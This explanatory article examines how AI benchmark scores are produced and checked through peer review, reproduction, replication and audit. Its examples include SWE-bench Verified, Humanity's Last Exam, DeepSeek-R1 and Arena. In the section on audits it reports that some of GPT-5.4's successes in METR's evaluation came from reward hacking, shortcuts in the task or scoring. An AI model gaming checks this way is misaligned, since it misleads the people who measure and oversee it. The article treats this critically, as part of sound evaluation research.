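# Peer review and independent replication of AI benchmark results, and the critique of journal publishing

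## What a benchmark score depends on, and four ways to check it

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used for measuring and comparing AI models. GPQA Diamond, for instance, has 198 multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from real software projects, each of which a model has to solve by changing the project's code. A company releasing a new model usually lists the model's scores on a selection of benchmarks in a release post on its website. Scores also appear on commercial leaderboards and in preprints, which are papers posted before, or without, review by a journal or conference.

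Few of these benchmark scores go through peer review, the traditional check on scientific claims. How much that matters depends on what reviewers can find out about a score, and on whether other checks can find out more. Journals, which organise much of the world's peer review, also have critics, who object to their profits, their charges and their use of unpaid reviewers. It helps to start with the score itself, because "80%" leaves out most of what produced it.

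### The parts of a score

A benchmark comes with questions and an answer key, but whoever runs it chooses nearly everything else, including the prompt, the text that puts each question to the model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks, looked at four public programs for running GPQA Diamond and found four different prompts, two of which tell the model to think step by step. The default temperature, which sets how random the choice of each word is, is 0 in one program, 0.5 in two and 1 in another. These choices seem to matter little today on a simple test like this. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and the temperature for one model, gpt-oss, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that chance alone could produce with so few questions.

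On software tasks, the model works as an agent that opens files, runs commands, edits code and tries again. It does this through a harness, which many engineers call a "scaffold": the software and settings that give the model its tasks and collect its answers. Epoch AI reports that changing only the harness can change scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

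A benchmark score also depends on the computer that runs the test. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that a model carries out through a command line. The engineers kept the Claude model, the harness and the tasks fixed, and changed only the limits on computing resources such as memory, in six steps. The score was 6 percentage points higher with no limits than with the tightest ones. Part of the gain came from fewer crashes, but looser limits also let the model use methods that need more resources. On one task, for example, some models begin by installing a large set of data-analysis software, and under tight limits the machine runs out of memory before they have written any of the solution.

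A model's name also doesn't always tell readers which model produced the answers. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights, the trained numbers that make up a model, yet R&D World (2026) lists them at 84.3 and 88.0 on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Fable 5 has a safeguard that hands some tasks to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, partway through. Companies that host other developers' models can also affect the results. Epoch AI found that gpt-oss performed the same at all three of its reasoning levels on Amazon's service because the setting never reached the model.

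Then someone has to mark the answers. For multiple choice, a program looks for a letter. For SWE-bench Verified, it runs the software project's own tests on the changed code. Evaluators often use a second AI model to mark free-text answers. They also have to decide how to score a refusal or a crash, and what to do with tasks that will not run. OpenAI scored its o3 and o4-mini models on 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems because of infrastructure problems, while Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page gives results on 484.

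The number of attempts, and the way an evaluator combines them, can matter more than any of this. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, in 136 groups of four close variants, and collected six answers to each question from every model. Suppose a model gets five of its six answers right on every variant in a group. Its average on a single try is 5/6, or 83%, but the same answers can give very different scores if the evaluator draws four of the six at random for each question. If one correct answer in four is enough, the score is 100%, because only one of the six answers is wrong. If all four must be correct, the score is 5/15, or 33%, because 5 of the 15 ways to draw four answers leave out the wrong one. If all four must be correct on all four variants, the score is (1/3)⁴, or about 1%.

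Real models are more accurate than that, but their scores change in the same way. These are Kelly and colleagues' results for one Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon. The reasoning effort setting controls how much the model works through a problem before it answers.

| What counts as success | Reasoning effort | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A single try | High | 95.6% |
| At least one of 4 tries at a question | High | 97.0% |
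| All 4 tries at a question | High | 93.8% |
| At least one of 16 tries across a group of variants | High | 100% |
| All 16 tries across a group of variants | High | 80.5% |
| All 16 tries across a group of variants | Low | 63.1% |

The scoring rule can change which of two models ranks higher. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol leads Gemini 4 Carbon on single tries, 96.1% to 95.6%, but trails it when all 16 tries must be right, 79.1% to 80.5%. Both gaps are well within the margin of error. Kelly and colleagues count refusals as failures, which lowers Claude Opus 5.5's score by 4.4 percentage points under the strictest rule.

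### Four checks and their names

In peer review, outside experts read a manuscript and advise on whether to publish it. They usually don't rerun any of the work. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues, 2026) describes reanalyzing submissions before publication as an ideal that some journals have begun to pursue.

Reproduction means measuring the same model again on the same questions by the stated method, to see whether the score is the same. Replication means testing the same claim with new questions, a new setup or other models. Running the old questions through a different harness is therefore replication.

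In an audit, an outsider inspects what a result depends on: the questions, the answer key, the data, the rules or people's conduct. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes an example. METR, an evaluation organisation, estimates how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete at a given level of reliability. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was roughly 13 hours. People then read through the runs and found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, in which a model earns credit through a shortcut in the task or the scoring. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Repeating the test with the same scoring rule might well have given 13 hours again.

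Other writers use these words differently, sometimes with the meanings swapped. *Terminologies for Reproducible Research* (Barba, 2018) traces the confusion. From about 1990, the geophysicist Jon Claerbout's group at Stanford worked towards "reproducible" research, which colleagues could regenerate from the original data and code. In 2006, Peng and colleagues, writing on epidemiology, reserved "replication" for the confirmation of a finding by independent investigators with independent data. A 2009 machine learning workshop paper then swapped the two terms, with "I think it reasonable" as the only justification, and others followed.

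The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional society in computing, awards two kinds of badge to papers whose results other teams have confirmed. According to ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), it swapped the definitions of the two badges in May 2020, so the meaning of a badge in the archives depends on its date. A "Results Replicated" badge from April 2020 means that another team got the result with the authors' own materials, while one from June 2020 or later means that the team built everything independently.

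The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) follows the older usage, in which reproducibility involves the original data and code, and replicability involves new data. Researchers still disagree about the terms. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues had AI agents rewrite the analysis of 48 social-science papers from the description of the methods and the original data, and they call this reproduction. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (2024) classifies rewriting someone's code from scratch as replicability. *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (2021) found a "bewildering range" of terms, and definitions from six contexts that contradict one another. Readers who see that a benchmark result "replicates" therefore need to check what the second team kept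 the same.

These definitions are hard to apply to AI models for another reason. In many cases, the National Academies expect a reproduction to match the original result almost digit for digit. But a language model often answers the same question differently on a second run, so a faithful reproduction can only come close to the original score.

### Which faults each check can find

Suppose first that a developer invents a score. A peer reviewer sees a plausible number in a table and has little basis for detecting the invention. The natural check is to reproduce the score, provided that outsiders can obtain the same model and know the method. When the agents used by Kohler and colleagues failed to recover a published result, the cause was most often that the original paper had not fully specified its methods. A mismatch is therefore weak evidence of fraud, and vague methods are not the only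 innocent cause. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a news report from DeepLearning.AI, reports that several organisations could not fully evaluate Claude Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. They would have failed to reproduce even an honest score. Only an auditor with access to the original logs could determine what happened.

Rerunning a benchmark does not correct a wrong answer key. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports on 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers examined each problem, and OpenAI found serious faults in the tests or the description for 59.4% of them. One problem requires a change to a tool that draws diagrams of code. Its tests call a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so many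 correct solutions fail. OpenAI later explained that this is common in tests from real projects because programmers write them to confirm one specific change, not to accept every valid solution.

OpenAI was auditing a benchmark it had itself created. It built SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 candidate problems. Those experts missed many faults, which suggests that the problems are hard to check. Estimates of the share of flawed problems also differ. An earlier review by Epoch AI put it at 5% to 10%, while OpenAI's finding comes to about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, even if all the problems left out of its audit are sound. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

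Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Any public test is at risk of it, and SWE-bench Verified takes its problems from openly available code that many AI developers use for training. To check for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem over 15 turns. Given only a problem's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the description and the official fix, including the line numbers. All three models had evidently been trained on at least some of the problems and solutions.

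Rerunning a benchmark won't reveal contamination, because the contaminated score will just be reproduced. Newly written questions are a better test, though a lower score on them may only mean that they are harder. Which problems a model solves can also be a clue. OpenAI first became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible because their tests required details missing from the descriptions. A model that has already seen the official fix can supply those details, so flawed tests and contamination can make each other worse.

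Anyone who copies the setup behind an honest score from an unusual harness should get the same result, but the score can mislead readers who compare it with another model's. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports a gap of 23 percentage points on a benchmark called tau-bench between its own programming interface and the standard one. OpenAI's playbook recommends using the strongest credible harness to show what a model can do at its best. To support a claim that one model beats another, it recommends fixing the tasks, the scoring and the budget, and using either a shared harness or a standard set chosen in advance. The budget can make a large difference. In a test of hacking skills by the UK's AI Security Institute, letting models process ten times as much text improved performance by up to 59%. Peer reviewers can demand these details, and replicators can use a common harness to measure how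 much they matter.

The last case is a sound score on a test that does not measure what its name suggests, which researchers call a failure of construct validity. METR (2026) asked whether solutions that pass the tests of SWE-bench Verified are good enough to use. The Decoder, a news site, reports that four developers who maintain three of the projects behind the benchmark reviewed 296 AI-written contributions. They would have rejected about half of those that passed, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in such decisions. METR does not treat this as a fundamental limit on the models, since they had no chance to respond to comments as a human programmer would. The score is an accurate count of passed tests but a poor guide to how much usable work a model delivers unaided. Rerunning the benchmark would not reveal this problem, but a peer reviewer might notice it by comparing the claim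 with what the test checks.

The table sets the faults against the checks.

| Fault | Peer review | Reproduction | Replication | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented score | Rarely finds it | Finds it, given the same model and a full method | Raises suspicion | Finds it, given the original logs |
| Wrong answer key | Sometimes, if reviewers read the questions | Misses it: the error returns | Gives a hint at most | Finds it |
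| Contaminated test | Can only ask what the developer ruled out | Misses it: the inflated score returns | Finds it, with unseen questions | Often finds it, by probing the model or its training data |
| Honest score, unusual harness | Finds it, if the paper describes the harness | Confirms the score and misses the problem | Finds it, with a common harness | Finds it |
| Test that does not measure what its name says | Well placed to find it | Misses it | Only with a different kind of test | Finds it, if experts judge the work itself |

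Reproduction deals with only one of these faults, though it sounds the most rigorous of the four checks. It deals with that fault better than peer review can, but it can't replace having someone read the questions.

### Where results now appear

Each check needs a manuscript, a described method or a set of questions to examine, and a release post may offer little of this. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) argue in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* that press releases and company blogs have largely replaced peer-reviewed literature as the main way to establish what a model can do. Speed is probably part of the reason, because they note that five to six months usually pass between the submission deadline and publication at the leading AI conferences.

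Their study covers 11 developers, seven American or European and four Chinese. They chose these for their standing on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, and their place in Stanford University's AI Index. They manually recorded every benchmark in the main announcement for each of 139 model releases in 2025. They left out research papers and model cards, the more technical documents that often accompany a release, so the figures describe what companies advertise, not everything they disclose. Developers highlighted at least one benchmark in 112 of the releases.

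Together, the developers highlighted 231 benchmarks. Of these, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release. Even the most popular, the mathematics test AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements. So for most of these benchmarks, readers of release posts have no rival's score to compare with the developer's own, let alone an independent score.

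Announcements also label the same benchmark differently. LiveCodeBench's creators describe it as a programming test, but only 53.7% of the announcements presented it as one. DeepSeek and Mistral have offered it as evidence of reasoning, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

Baack and colleagues also found that, across the whole set, 43.9% of the benchmark authors' affiliations were with industry and 39.0% with universities. For benchmarks published in 2025, the figures were 49.3% and 33.0%, and industry's share was 64.5% for the 2025 benchmarks that Western developers highlighted. These figures only suggest a shift toward industry, because all the announcements date from one year and the older benchmarks in them are the ones that stayed in use, which may not be typical of their time. Industry authorship also covers more than developers testing models on their own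 benchmarks, but 36 of the 231 benchmarks came wholly or partly from a developer that then reported its own model's score on them. Just over half of those 36 were new in 2025.

Criticism of a benchmark does not seem to deter developers from using it. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) gathered about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 whose main subject is the limitations of benchmarking. Even a specific finding may change little. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse reported on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. It found that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions had answers that conflict with peer-reviewed literature. More than 60% of the benchmark's mentions in the 2025 announcements came after that report, although at most half the year remained.

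## What conference and journal reviewers check in an evaluation

Peer reviewers see many of the benchmarks used in release posts but few of the scores. Researchers who build a benchmark usually write a paper about it, with results for a few current models, and submit it to a conference. The leading AI conferences play much the same role as journals in other sciences. Outside experts review full-length papers, and the conference publishes the accepted ones in its proceedings.

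NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, renamed its Datasets and Benchmarks track the Evaluations and Datasets track for 2026. It explained the change partly by noting that researchers often disagree because they designed and reported their evaluations differently. The track now explicitly invites papers that only criticise, audit or reproduce an earlier evaluation, and authors don't have to show that one model beats another.

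### A benchmark paper at NeurIPS

A team with a new benchmark had to submit its paper, data and code for the 2026 conference by 6 May. Review is double-blind by default, so reviewers and authors do not know each other's names. A team submitting a dataset can opt out if it cannot hide where the data came from, but benchmark papers must stay double-blind.

NeurIPS requires that reviewers be able to open the data at submission without asking the authors for it, and it may reject a paper without review if they can't. Code is compulsory when the main contribution is something other people will run, such as a benchmark suite or a test environment. A purely analytical paper may leave out the code if it gives enough detail for reviewers to judge the claims. NeurIPS's reviewer instructions are a little looser, since they only "strongly encourage" code for papers on benchmark design and let authors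 justify its absence. All the data and code must be public by the final version.

In its answers to authors' questions, NeurIPS (2026) makes an exception that lets them keep a test set private, for instance to avoid contamination, as long as the paper describes it and the public part of the data is the main contribution. Authors may also restrict access to sensitive material such as medical records, but only through an established procedure open to a large section of the public. A benchmark whose questions are all secret doesn't fit these rules, even if there are good reasons for the secrecy. Authors also can't quietly fix their data after the deadline, and NeurIPS may remove a paper if a change invalidates its reviews.

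NeurIPS reviewers had four weeks in 2026, from 29 May to 25 June. They received an automated report on each new dataset showing whether the links work and whether the authors have filled in a standard description file. Reviewers have to judge the rest themselves. For a benchmark paper, NeurIPS asks them to consider how carefully the authors designed the tasks and chose the questions, and whether they have dealt with the risk that models will soon reach the maximum score. It also asks, "Could another team re-run the benchmark from this paper?"

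Reviewers of a benchmark paper don't have to repeat its measurements or work through a sample of its questions. They do have to check that the required code link works and that the code is executable, and NeurIPS advises those who run the code to use an isolated environment because nobody has checked it for security. The main text is limited to nine pages, and reviewers may skip the supplementary material, where authors often put the full prompts. A conscientious reviewer may do much more than is required.

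Authors then answer the reviews and discuss them with the reviewers. NeurIPS announced its decisions on 24 September, though another set of reviewers might have decided differently. For accepted papers, NeurIPS publishes the reviews and discussion without the reviewers' names, so readers can at least see which doubts the reviewers raised and how the authors replied.

### Where someone does run the code

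MLSys, a conference on the computing systems behind machine learning, has a separate committee that tests authors' software. Under its 2026 *Call for Artifact Evaluations*, authors whose papers were accepted could submit their software, data and instructions by 8 March. The committee then had about a month to check whether the material was available, worked and produced the paper's main results. Members could contact the authors anonymously if something would not run. Papers that passed received badges, including "Results Reproduced".

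The MLSys committee reproduces results, which NeurIPS does not require of its benchmark reviewers, but this check has limits. The committee follows the authors' own instructions with the authors' own files, so it repeats any mistake in those files. Taking part is optional and has no effect on acceptance, so a paper without a badge may have failed the check or never entered it. MLSys also recruits early-career researchers, including first-year doctoral students, as reviewers. They may be able to run a program but less able to recognise a faulty chemistry question.

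Researchers can also test other people's published claims through the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge. The computer scientist Joelle Pineau started it in 2018 as an experiment in which people picked a paper, tried to reproduce it and reported what happened. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* describes how university courses, such as one in Amsterdam, built their teaching around the challenge. More senior researchers had less reason to join, because a reproduction offers no new method or record score. The organisers tried to change this by finding better places to publish. Since 2023 they have used *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal that reviews papers openly and year-round. The challenge became an official NeurIPS track in 2026.

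The main review takes place at TMLR, which must accept a study with a "reproducibility certification" before the challenge's committee briefly checks that it fits the track. The committee welcomes both failed and successful reproductions. NeurIPS scheduled author notifications for 7 October. The selected papers are on the programme of the Sydney conference from 6 to 13 December, but they remain TMLR papers and do not appear in the NeurIPS proceedings.

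The certification alone doesn't mean that anyone measured a particular score again. For example, in May 2026, TMLR (2026) listed one for a survey of datasets and benchmarks for a family of robot-control models. Readers have to read the paper to find out what its authors repeated.

The challenge is also of limited use for checking release posts, because NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* restricts it to claims from papers published at top machine learning conferences and in top journals since 2025. Scores that appear only in a release post or on a leaderboard are therefore ineligible. Read literally, the rule also excludes scores that appear only in a preprint. A team could partly work around this limit by reproducing the results in an eligible benchmark paper and then adding newer models as an extension.

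The Evaluations and Datasets track is the better route because it accepts reproductions and audits of earlier evaluations, wherever the original results appeared. A team that doubts a company's score can measure it again and submit its study for peer review. But someone has to volunteer to do the work, and the developer doesn't have to take part.

### DeepSeek-R1 in *Nature*

Developers rarely submit their own models to a journal. The best-known exception is R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. *Nature* published the DeepSeek team's paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), that September. R1 learned much of its step-by-step reasoning by automated trial and error, with rewards for success. DeepSeek had released the model's weights, so outsiders could run it.

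According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the DeepSeek team responded to reviewers' comments by toning down language that described the model as if it were a person and clarifying technical details, including the kinds of training data and the model's safety. Lewis Tunstall, a reviewer and an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face, called the paper "a very welcome precedent" and argued that a model's risks are hard to judge when developers don't share such information. Another reviewer, Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, said in Science News's *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand", which lets other people verify and improve its methods.

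In an editorial on the peer review of DeepSeek's R1 model, *Nature* invited other developers to submit their models for review. It argued that a company's own technical documents only give information one way, while peer review lets reviewers ask questions, with an independent editor overseeing the exchange. For example, reviewers examining R1's benchmark scores asked whether test questions could have ended up in its training data. DeepSeek described its precautions and added results on benchmarks released after the model.

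This is a good example of what peer review can add to a reported score, because reviewers can hold up publication until a developer answers such a question, and nobody can do that with a release post. The new results were also useful evidence against contamination, but DeepSeek supplied them itself. Reviewers can make a developer explain its results and produce more, but that isn't the same as an outsider reproducing them.

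A researcher in AI governance criticized the paper in a commentary for the journal *Discover Artificial Intelligence* and explained the criticism in a blog post, *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*. The critic praises the technical work but objects that the main text describes the training data in one sentence, as coming from the internet. The 83 pages of supplementary material give counts for the mathematics problems and code, but leave out exactly where the data came from, how DeepSeek collected them and whether copyright is an issue. The critic considers the safety tests thorough but static, whereas malicious users try new attacks. The critic also faults the paper for not discussing who is responsible when the model produces harmful content, and recommends standard documentation of data and independent audits.

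Some of these complaints have little to do with whether R1's scores are right. A paper can report an accurate mathematics score without discussing legal responsibility. The complaint about data matters more, because outsiders who can't inspect the training data can't search it for test questions. They have to rely on the developer's account of its precautions, or on newer tests.

### What accepted benchmark papers leave out

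R1 is a single, prominent case. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives a broader view of what gets through review, covering benchmark papers from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. The researchers began with 46,114 articles, nearly all from 2018 to 2024. A keyword search of titles and abstracts left 2,189. A language model discarded clearly irrelevant papers, and 29 experts read the remaining 522 and kept 445. The experts recorded what each benchmark was meant to measure, how it did so and what its authors concluded.

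Bean and colleagues were mainly interested in construct validity, or whether a test measures what its name suggests. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, shows why this can be hard to establish. Its creators present it as a probe of informal reasoning, but a model can also lose marks by misreading a problem or making an arithmetic error. Bean and colleagues judge it generally valid for school mathematics but advise caution about extending the result to "logical reasoning".

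| What the paper contains | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| A definition of what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Evidence that it measures this | 53.4% |
| A comparison with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| A comparison with human performance | 32.4% |
| Error estimates or statistical tests for comparing results | 16.0% |

Even where the authors gave definitions, 47.8% of these were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. 12.3% took all their questions from convenient sources, which can distort a test in ways that are easy to overlook. AIME, for example, is a mathematics competition that bars calculators, so its questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A good score on it is poor evidence of how a model handles awkward numbers.

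The lowest figure in the table, 16.0%, is perhaps the most worrying because this fault is easy to fix. Suppose a model gets 80% on a test of 200 questions. The standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or about 2.8 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of roughly 5.5 points either way. If another model gets 83%, its lead could easily be due to chance. A reviewer can ask for this calculation without access to any model, yet most of these papers were published without it or a similar one.

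The percentages are somewhat uncertain. For the 46 papers that two experts coded, agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Bean and colleagues looked only at accepted papers, so they have no comparison group and can't show whether review improved those papers or whether rejected and unreviewed benchmarks are worse. They also note that their sample misses benchmarks that industry labs release without formal review. But the study does show that reviewers at leading conferences routinely accepted papers with these gaps.

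Conferences publish criticism of their own output. *Measuring what Matters* appeared in the 2025 edition of the same NeurIPS track that had accepted some of the benchmarks it criticizes. In its 2026 instructions, NeurIPS also asks reviewers to consider which claims a benchmark supports and under what assumptions. It is too early to tell whether this will change what they accept.

### Faulty questions

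Bean and colleagues could find missing definitions and statistics by reading papers, but finding a wrong answer key requires reading the questions, which takes far more work.

The original SWE-bench appeared at ICLR, a leading conference, in 2024. Later that year, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified because it had found many faults in the original. Some tests rejected correct solutions, some descriptions were too vague, and some tests could fail just because of the operating system or Python version. The engineers who screened the new version worked with OpenAI and were not conference reviewers, and they missed many of its faults.

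OpenAI's February 2026 audit sorted those faults by kind. In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required details of the solution that the description did not mention. In another 18.8%, they checked for features beyond those described. One of these problems comes from SymPy, a program for symbolic mathematics, where a programmer had fixed three separate bugs in one function with a single change. The problem description mentions only one of the bugs, but the tests cover all three, so a model that does exactly what it is asked fails.

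At least six engineers reviewed each problem in the audit, so covering little more than a quarter of one benchmark took at least 828 individual judgements. No conference could expect this of reviewers who have a few weeks and other papers to read. Reviewers can fairly be excused for not checking this closely, but their approval is therefore weak evidence that the answer key is correct.

OpenAI then advised developers to switch to another test, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best models improved from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It later audited that test too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated these by running the tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 tasks (27.4%) were broken. Five engineers also reviewed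 each flagged task, which gave a count of 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its advice to use the test. The true share could be higher, since any broken tasks that the filter missed did not get the closer review.

A high score does not prove that a benchmark is sound. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, the best model, which scored above 80%, must have passed some of them. This can happen because some of the tests are too lenient and accept incomplete work. On other broken tasks, a model may have guessed the hidden requirement or remembered the official solution.

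OpenAI notes that such faults have become easier to find because current models can inspect prompts, tests and solutions in depth and at scale. But NeurIPS bars reviewers in this track from using any language model or AI agent, both to protect confidential submissions and because researchers are still working out good practice. Confidentiality is a serious concern for an unpublished paper, but it seems a weaker reason when the authors have already put the questions online. Authors can still run such checks on their own benchmarks before submitting them.

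Humanity's Last Exam went through several rounds of review before *Nature* published it. Its organisers, the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, describe the process in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). Contributors first tried each question on several leading models, and it advanced only if the models failed. More than 70,000 attempts yielded about 13,000 such questions. Reviewers with graduate degrees then gave each question one to three reviews to help refine it, before organisers and experts approved the final set. The public part has 2,500 questions. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500 to attract good submissions.

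FutureHouse audited the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam and found that about 29% of the answers conflicted with published literature. It blamed the rules for writing and reviewing questions. Contributors had to write questions that the models got wrong, which encouraged trick questions, and reviewers did not have to verify the full reasoning behind an answer if that would take more than five minutes. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter, and the official answer was oganesson. FutureHouse objected that people have only ever made five atoms of it, that it is probably a solid, and that published estimates of the Earth's noble gases leave it out. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions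 that it had vetted.

Selecting questions that models get wrong raises the share of questions with wrong official answers. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have a wrong official answer, and that the models solve 80% of the 950 sound questions but never match a wrong official answer. The filter then removes 760 sound questions and keeps all 50 faulty ones, so the faulty share rises from 5% to 21% (50 of 240). Benchmarks built from models' failures therefore need unusually careful checking.

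The organisers responded with their own check, and the revised preprint of *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) puts the rate of expert disagreement at about 18% for a set of biology, chemistry and health questions. They added that the rate on the health questions would rise to 25% if one dissenting expert were enough to flag a question, a rule they consider close to FutureHouse's method. Much of the gap between 18% and 29% may therefore come from the rule for counting a question as faulty. They also argue that such disagreement is normal for questions at this level, which may be true, but questions on which experts disagree are a poor fit for a test that marks every answer right or wrong.

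FutureHouse's findings came out while *Nature* was considering the paper, which it received on 7 May 2025 and accepted on 25 November. According to the published abstract, every question has a solution that is "unambiguous and easily verifiable".

### Approval of a test and approval of a score

*Nature* approved *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, which reports scores for eight models. The highest is GPT-5's 25.3%. The paper explains that every model received the same standard prompt and that OpenAI's o3-mini marked the answers. It lists three of the models separately because their developers could have seen the public questions before releasing the models. The authors post newer results on a website.

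When a developer announces a score on Humanity's Last Exam, *Nature*'s reviewers have not seen that score, and the developer may have used a quite different setup from the published one. The same is true of scores on any benchmark published at NeurIPS. A company may be right to call a test peer-reviewed, but that is not evidence that anyone outside the company has checked its score.

Publication takes too long for reviewers to keep up with new models. At NeurIPS in 2026, authors waited 141 days from the full-paper deadline to the decision, and seven months until the conference opened. The paper on Humanity's Last Exam took nearly nine months from submission to publication on 28 January 2026, a year after the preprint. R1 was about eight months old when the paper on it appeared in *Nature*. The best score in the Humanity's Last Exam paper for a model available at the time of the preprint is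 8.5%, for R1 on the text-only questions. GPT-5 had tripled that score before the paper was published.

Publication delay does less harm to the review of a benchmark's design than to the review of its scores. Sound questions and a sensible scoring rule remain useful when new models arrive, at least until developers train on the questions or models reach the top of the scale. Reviewers' time is therefore better spent on the design than on the table of scores, as long as somebody else measures the new models.

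## Which evaluation organisations submit their methods to outside review

Evaluation organisations are bodies other than a model's developer that test AI models and publish the results. They include companies, nonprofits and government institutes, and they do much of the testing of new models. They publish scores faster than peer reviewers can check them, but outsiders can still review their methods.

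A few questions help in judging any of these organisations. Is there a paper about its method, and did outside experts review it? Can other people get the code and data? Does the organisation record its changes, take outside advice and correct its mistakes in public?

Reviewers approve the version of a method that they read, and the organisation may have changed it since. An organisation may also have had its methods reviewed without announcing it, so finding no record of a review doesn't prove that there was none.

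### Companies that rank models

Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, ranks models by users' votes. In its original format, a user types a request, two unnamed models answer, and the user picks the better answer. Arena then finds the scores that best fit all the votes under the Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors from match results. The predicted probability that a model with score a beats one with score b is 1/(1 + e^(b − a)), so a model with a one-point lead should win about 73% of the time.

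The company Arena refers readers to three academic papers on its method in its policy statement, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*. *Chatbot Arena*, by Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, introduced the platform and went through peer review at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, in 2024. Arena has also published its ranking code, Arena-Rank, and a fraction of its data.

Arena says this means that "anyone can audit our leaderboard using publicly released data", which slightly overstates what outsiders can do. With the code and a sample of the votes, they can check the calculation and see how much the ranking depends on its assumptions. Without the remaining votes, they cannot recompute the full leaderboard or look for suspicious patterns in those votes.

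Arena has logged every change to its leaderboard methods since July 2025 in its *Leaderboard Changelog*, often in enough detail for a reader to disagree. In March 2026, for example, it began turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into contests between two models, and on 12 May it started counting the votes from those contests. It reported that these votes came from longer and harder requests, more of them about coding. It had also found that users favoured the answer on the left, and that models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the earlier answers in the chat. Arena added a term for each bias to its formula so that neither would affect the models' scores.

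These corrections look sensible, but they also show how much the leaderboard has changed since ICML's reviewers saw it, in both its mix of requests and its formula. Arena has also added leaderboards that a 2024 review could not have covered, such as Agent Arena, launched in June 2026 to measure how models behave when they carry out tasks for users.

Agent Arena's "steerability" score originally counted only whether a model fixed a mistake right after a user corrected it, so a model that needed little correcting could score lower than one that needed much more. A model that made 2 mistakes in 100 turns and fixed one would score 50%, while a model that made 20 and fixed 16 would score 80%. On 30 September, Arena changed the score to count every turn it could judge, including those where the model got things right the first time. Twelve days later it corrected a similar fault in its measure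 of how well models use the command line, which had given no credit for flawless use.

A careful reviewer might well have spotted the steerability problem from the definition alone. But Arena fixed it less than four months after launching the leaderboard, which is less time than NeurIPS takes to decide on a paper. For a measure that changes this often, a good public log may be more useful than a single review. The log relies on Arena to notice faults and report them candidly, though Arena credits users' feedback for many of its improvements.

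Artificial Analysis, another company, combines several benchmarks into one number, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. It self-publishes the method in *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Version 5.0.1 has nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general ability.

The company discloses the weight of every evaluation, the number of attempts, the general settings and, for its own tests, the full prompts. It has also released its agent harness, Stirrup. If technical failures persist after 30 retries, staff look at the affected questions, and the company withholds results that the failures have distorted.

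There is no known outside review of the Index as a whole. Artificial Analysis uses benchmarks by other groups, and peer reviewers have examined at least one of the sources. HLE-Diamond, which counts for 10% of the Index, takes its 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which went through peer review at *Nature*. That review did not cover the selection of these 1,000 questions or the other 90% of the Index.

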